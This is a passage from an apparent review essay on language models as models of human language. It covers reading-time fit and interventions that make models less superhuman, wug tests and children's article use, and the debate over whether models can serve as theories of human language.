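No direct successor seems to have run HLB's ten experiments on newer models, so its rankings describe systems from 2024 and earlier. Later work has tended to test a single model on more experiments. Shah and colleagues mention Centaur, a 2025 model of human behaviour, as an example. A lucky choice of items or scoring rule is less likely to explain a fit across many experiments.

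### Changing a model and predicting the result

Comparing finished models with people does not show which of a model's many properties produces the match. An intervention changes one property and keeps the others fixed. If the match disappears, that property was necessary for it, at least in that kind of model.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes experiments on which of two rules networks learn for forming English questions. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to form questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues showed that a more realistic training objective, on the same data, leads models to learn the rule based on sentence structure. What a network learns from examples that fit both rules therefore depends partly on what it is trained to predict. These experiments can't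 show which objective, if any, a child's brain has.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, set out a programme of interventions for reading. They attribute the strongest models' poor fit to the two causes discussed earlier, knowledge memorised from training text and perfect access to the preceding words. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model will predict "Tupelo", which many readers can't. When a passage is repeated, models give its words probabilities close to 1, while readers speed up much less than they would if they remembered the words exactly.

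Perfect access to earlier words also makes models better than people at difficult sentences. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers lose track of who ate the malt, and model probabilities don't predict how much readers slow down at "ate". People also often accept agreement errors when a nearby noun misleads them, and transformers do so much less. One group reduced the mismatch on sentences like the rat example by giving less weight to very frequent earlier words, reasoning that readers are unlikely to retain them.

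The most convincing evidence comes from studies that vary the readers as well as the model. Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg trained models further on text from fields such as biology and physics. This improved the models' predictions of how experts in the field read, but only up to a point, after which more training made the predictions worse. When a gain in fit depends on matching the model's knowledge to the reader's, knowledge is probably part of the cause, whereas a general gain could have many causes.

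Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary because most of it comes from newspaper articles and stories not designed to test memory. They propose recording reading times for sentences about real people and places, and asking the same readers which facts they knew. If the hypothesis is right, removing a fact from a model should bring the model's surprisal closer to that of readers who didn't know the fact and further from that of readers who did. For short-term memory, they suggest texts that make readers recall a list or a character's name after varying amounts of intervening text.

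They also want to change how models learn. An ordinary model is trained to predict the exact next word, so it learns to give "Tupelo" a high probability, while a reader who doesn't know the answer just expects a city. Training that gave partial credit for words of similar meaning might make the model spread its probability across cities too. Another possibility is to return to recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which can't keep every word because their running summary has a fixed size.

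When Thamma and Heilbron gave small transformers a fading memory, the fit to reading times got worse, which is a serious difficulty for these proposals. Oh and Linzen acknowledge this as a contrary result. Trying different kinds of forgetting until one fits would explain little, because the change would be chosen for its fit. Fine-tuning GPT-2 directly on reading times had the same drawback. To explain more, the chosen kind of forgetting would also have to predict something else, such as which names readers fail to recall.

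### What failing a wug test shows

Children's test results are an especially clear example of how a mismatch can mislead. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, argue that the wug test reliably elicits correct answers only from first-graders, although children know the plural rule by the age of two. The test requires children to learn a new word in a laboratory and then inflect it on request. A child who can't do this may still say "cats" and "dogs" correctly at home.

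Mistakes such as "foots" and "goed" are better evidence of a rule than correct forms, since children can't have copied them from adults. Berko's results complicate the claim slightly, because the age at which the test works depends on which ending it asks for. Most of her preschoolers already managed "wugs", while her first-graders still failed on most plurals like "tasses".

Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical can't be a requirement for competence, because children use language in sophisticated ways long before they can make such judgments.

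A small model may have learned an ending and still fail a prompted test because it misinterprets the question. This is less of a problem when researchers compare the probabilities of "veeded" and "ved", which requires no understanding of instructions. The tokenizer may still break an unfamiliar word into odd pieces, a difficulty with no exact equivalent in children. In either case, a pass is more informative than a failure, because neither a child nor a model can have memorised the answer.

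BabyLM's invented-word tests compared models with adults' preferences. A model with a child's amount of language experience might fail to match adults on the invented word "cormasive" and still be a good model of a child, but no one has collected children's answers to the same items.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang's remedy is to test models on what children say spontaneously. They took recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged two to three, found every place where a child used "a" or "the" with a noun, and gave 45 language models the preceding conversation. Each model assigned probabilities to the two articles in that spot, and the researchers compared the results with people in two ways.

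The first measure is overlap, the share of nouns that occur with both "a" and "the". Children's overlap is about 25 per cent, and a speaker who combined articles and nouns freely would show about 24 per cent. The expected figure is low because most nouns occur only a few times in any recording, and many strongly favour one article ("the bathroom", "a bath"). Children's low overlap, which some researchers have taken to mean that children memorise phrases, is therefore what a rule predicts.

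The second measure is how often a speaker changes the article that the other speaker used. When a parent says "Is it the dog?", a child who goes on talking about the same dog should normally say "the dog" too. In conversations between adults, speakers changed the article on 21.5 per cent of such occasions, and the children changed it on 22.6 per cent.

Thirty of the 45 models passed the first test, including some trained on only 10 million words. One of them matched the predicted overlap to three decimal places, but it changed the article 43 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people. It had learned that both articles go with any noun, but apparently little about when to use each. The overlap score alone would not have shown this difference from people.

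Item-by-item agreement didn't reveal the problem either. One BabyLM baseline chose the same article as the child in 90 per cent of cases and still failed the conversation test. Always choosing the article the children used most often with each noun would match them in 83 per cent of cases, so 90 per cent is less impressive than it seems.

Only two models passed both tests. One had trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion, while Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate that the children had heard 10 to 20 million. Passing meant only that the difference from people was not statistically significant with 12 children. The larger of the two models changed the article 23.9 per cent of the time and passed, while GPT-2 changed it 25.2 per cent of the time and failed. With more children, the larger model might have failed too. The contrast between roughly 22 and 43 per cent is much more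 reliable than the list of passes.

### Are language models theories of human language?

Few people in this debate say that language models replace linguistic theories. Futrell and Mahowald, among the most prominent defenders of research on the models, write that they do not. The linguist Philip Resnik, a critic, accepts that models are good tools. Someone who uses GPT-2 to estimate how predictable each word is needs good estimates, but needn't believe that GPT-2 works like a reader. The disagreement is about whether models can be more than tools.

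The psychologist David Marr said a thinking system could be described at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and its physical medium. In *Are language models models?*, Resnik assesses the claim that language models are models of people at each level. He finds it clearly false for the medium, poorly motivated for the procedure and problematic even for the problem. He asks readers to imagine aliens who have learned to write by reading everything people ever wrote, and questions why anyone would expect to find our mental mechanisms inside them.

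Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists who refused to study such aliens would be negligent. Resnik had mentioned sharks and dolphins, which both hunt prey, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald argue that dolphin scientists who gained access to sharks would still learn a great deal, for instance about which abilities hunting requires. This is a good defence of the research, but in making it they concede that a match in behaviour is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because sharks and dolphins both hunt successfully by different means.

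Futrell and Mahowald also make the stronger claim that some convergence is likely. The contravariance principle is the idea that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so systems that succeed at them should end up alike. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, which he thinks divides into quite distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning largely together.

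Neural networks trained on natural images develop units that respond to edges, much like cells in the early visual cortex of macaques. Futrell (2026) takes this to show that brains detect edges because doing so is an efficient way to process natural images. The match is informative because nobody built the edge detectors in, and because the explanation depends on the input and the task, not on the details of the network. Futrell wants to use language models in the same way, as systems to compare with people and not as substitutes for them.

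Another objection is that neural networks can learn to imitate anything. Ptolemy's epicycles, circles added to circles, could reproduce any planetary path, so matching a path with them did not explain it. If networks could learn any language equally well, their success with English would not explain anything either. Futrell and Mahowald point to a study they wrote with Julie Kallini and others, in which models learned English more easily than any of the "impossible" variants tested, which follow rules that no human language is thought to use. The models therefore have some biases that suit human language. People's biases are not absolute, since participants in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well and as fast as the real one.

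Wilcox and colleagues argue that a small model can serve as an existence proof of what is learnable from a child's input. Of the defences, this one depends least on how the model works. It holds despite most of the mismatches described in earlier sections, since a model that learns "the" before "kitty" can still show that some rule of grammar is learnable. It does not show how children learn the rule, and in *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt object that models explain the course of children's learning less well than linguistic theory does.

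Bazin and colleagues think that the existence proof hasn't succeeded. They reviewed models trained on up to 100 million words and found none that consistently reached human accuracy. On PoSH-Bench, a test of the rare constructions that arguments for innate grammar rely on, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50. On questions, GPT-2 was hardly better than chance, whatever the size or content of its training text. Children are close to adult ability by about five, after hearing about 50 million words. Wilcox and colleagues are more impressed by the models' overall results on grammar tests, where their best models came within a few points of people.

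The two assessments are compatible. Small models have learned much of ordinary grammar without built-in rules, but not yet the particular constructions that linguists have argued about for fifty years. Bazin and colleagues add that this failure doesn't show that learning them this way is impossible, or that children need innate grammar.

Bazin and colleagues also argue from the training text that models and children probably learn differently. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after training on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues reason that more childlike input should make a difference if models learn as children do. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them, so such speech may matter less to children than the argument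 assumes. In another of the studies they review, however, GPT-2 did better on a mixture of mostly transcribed speech than on Wikipedia.
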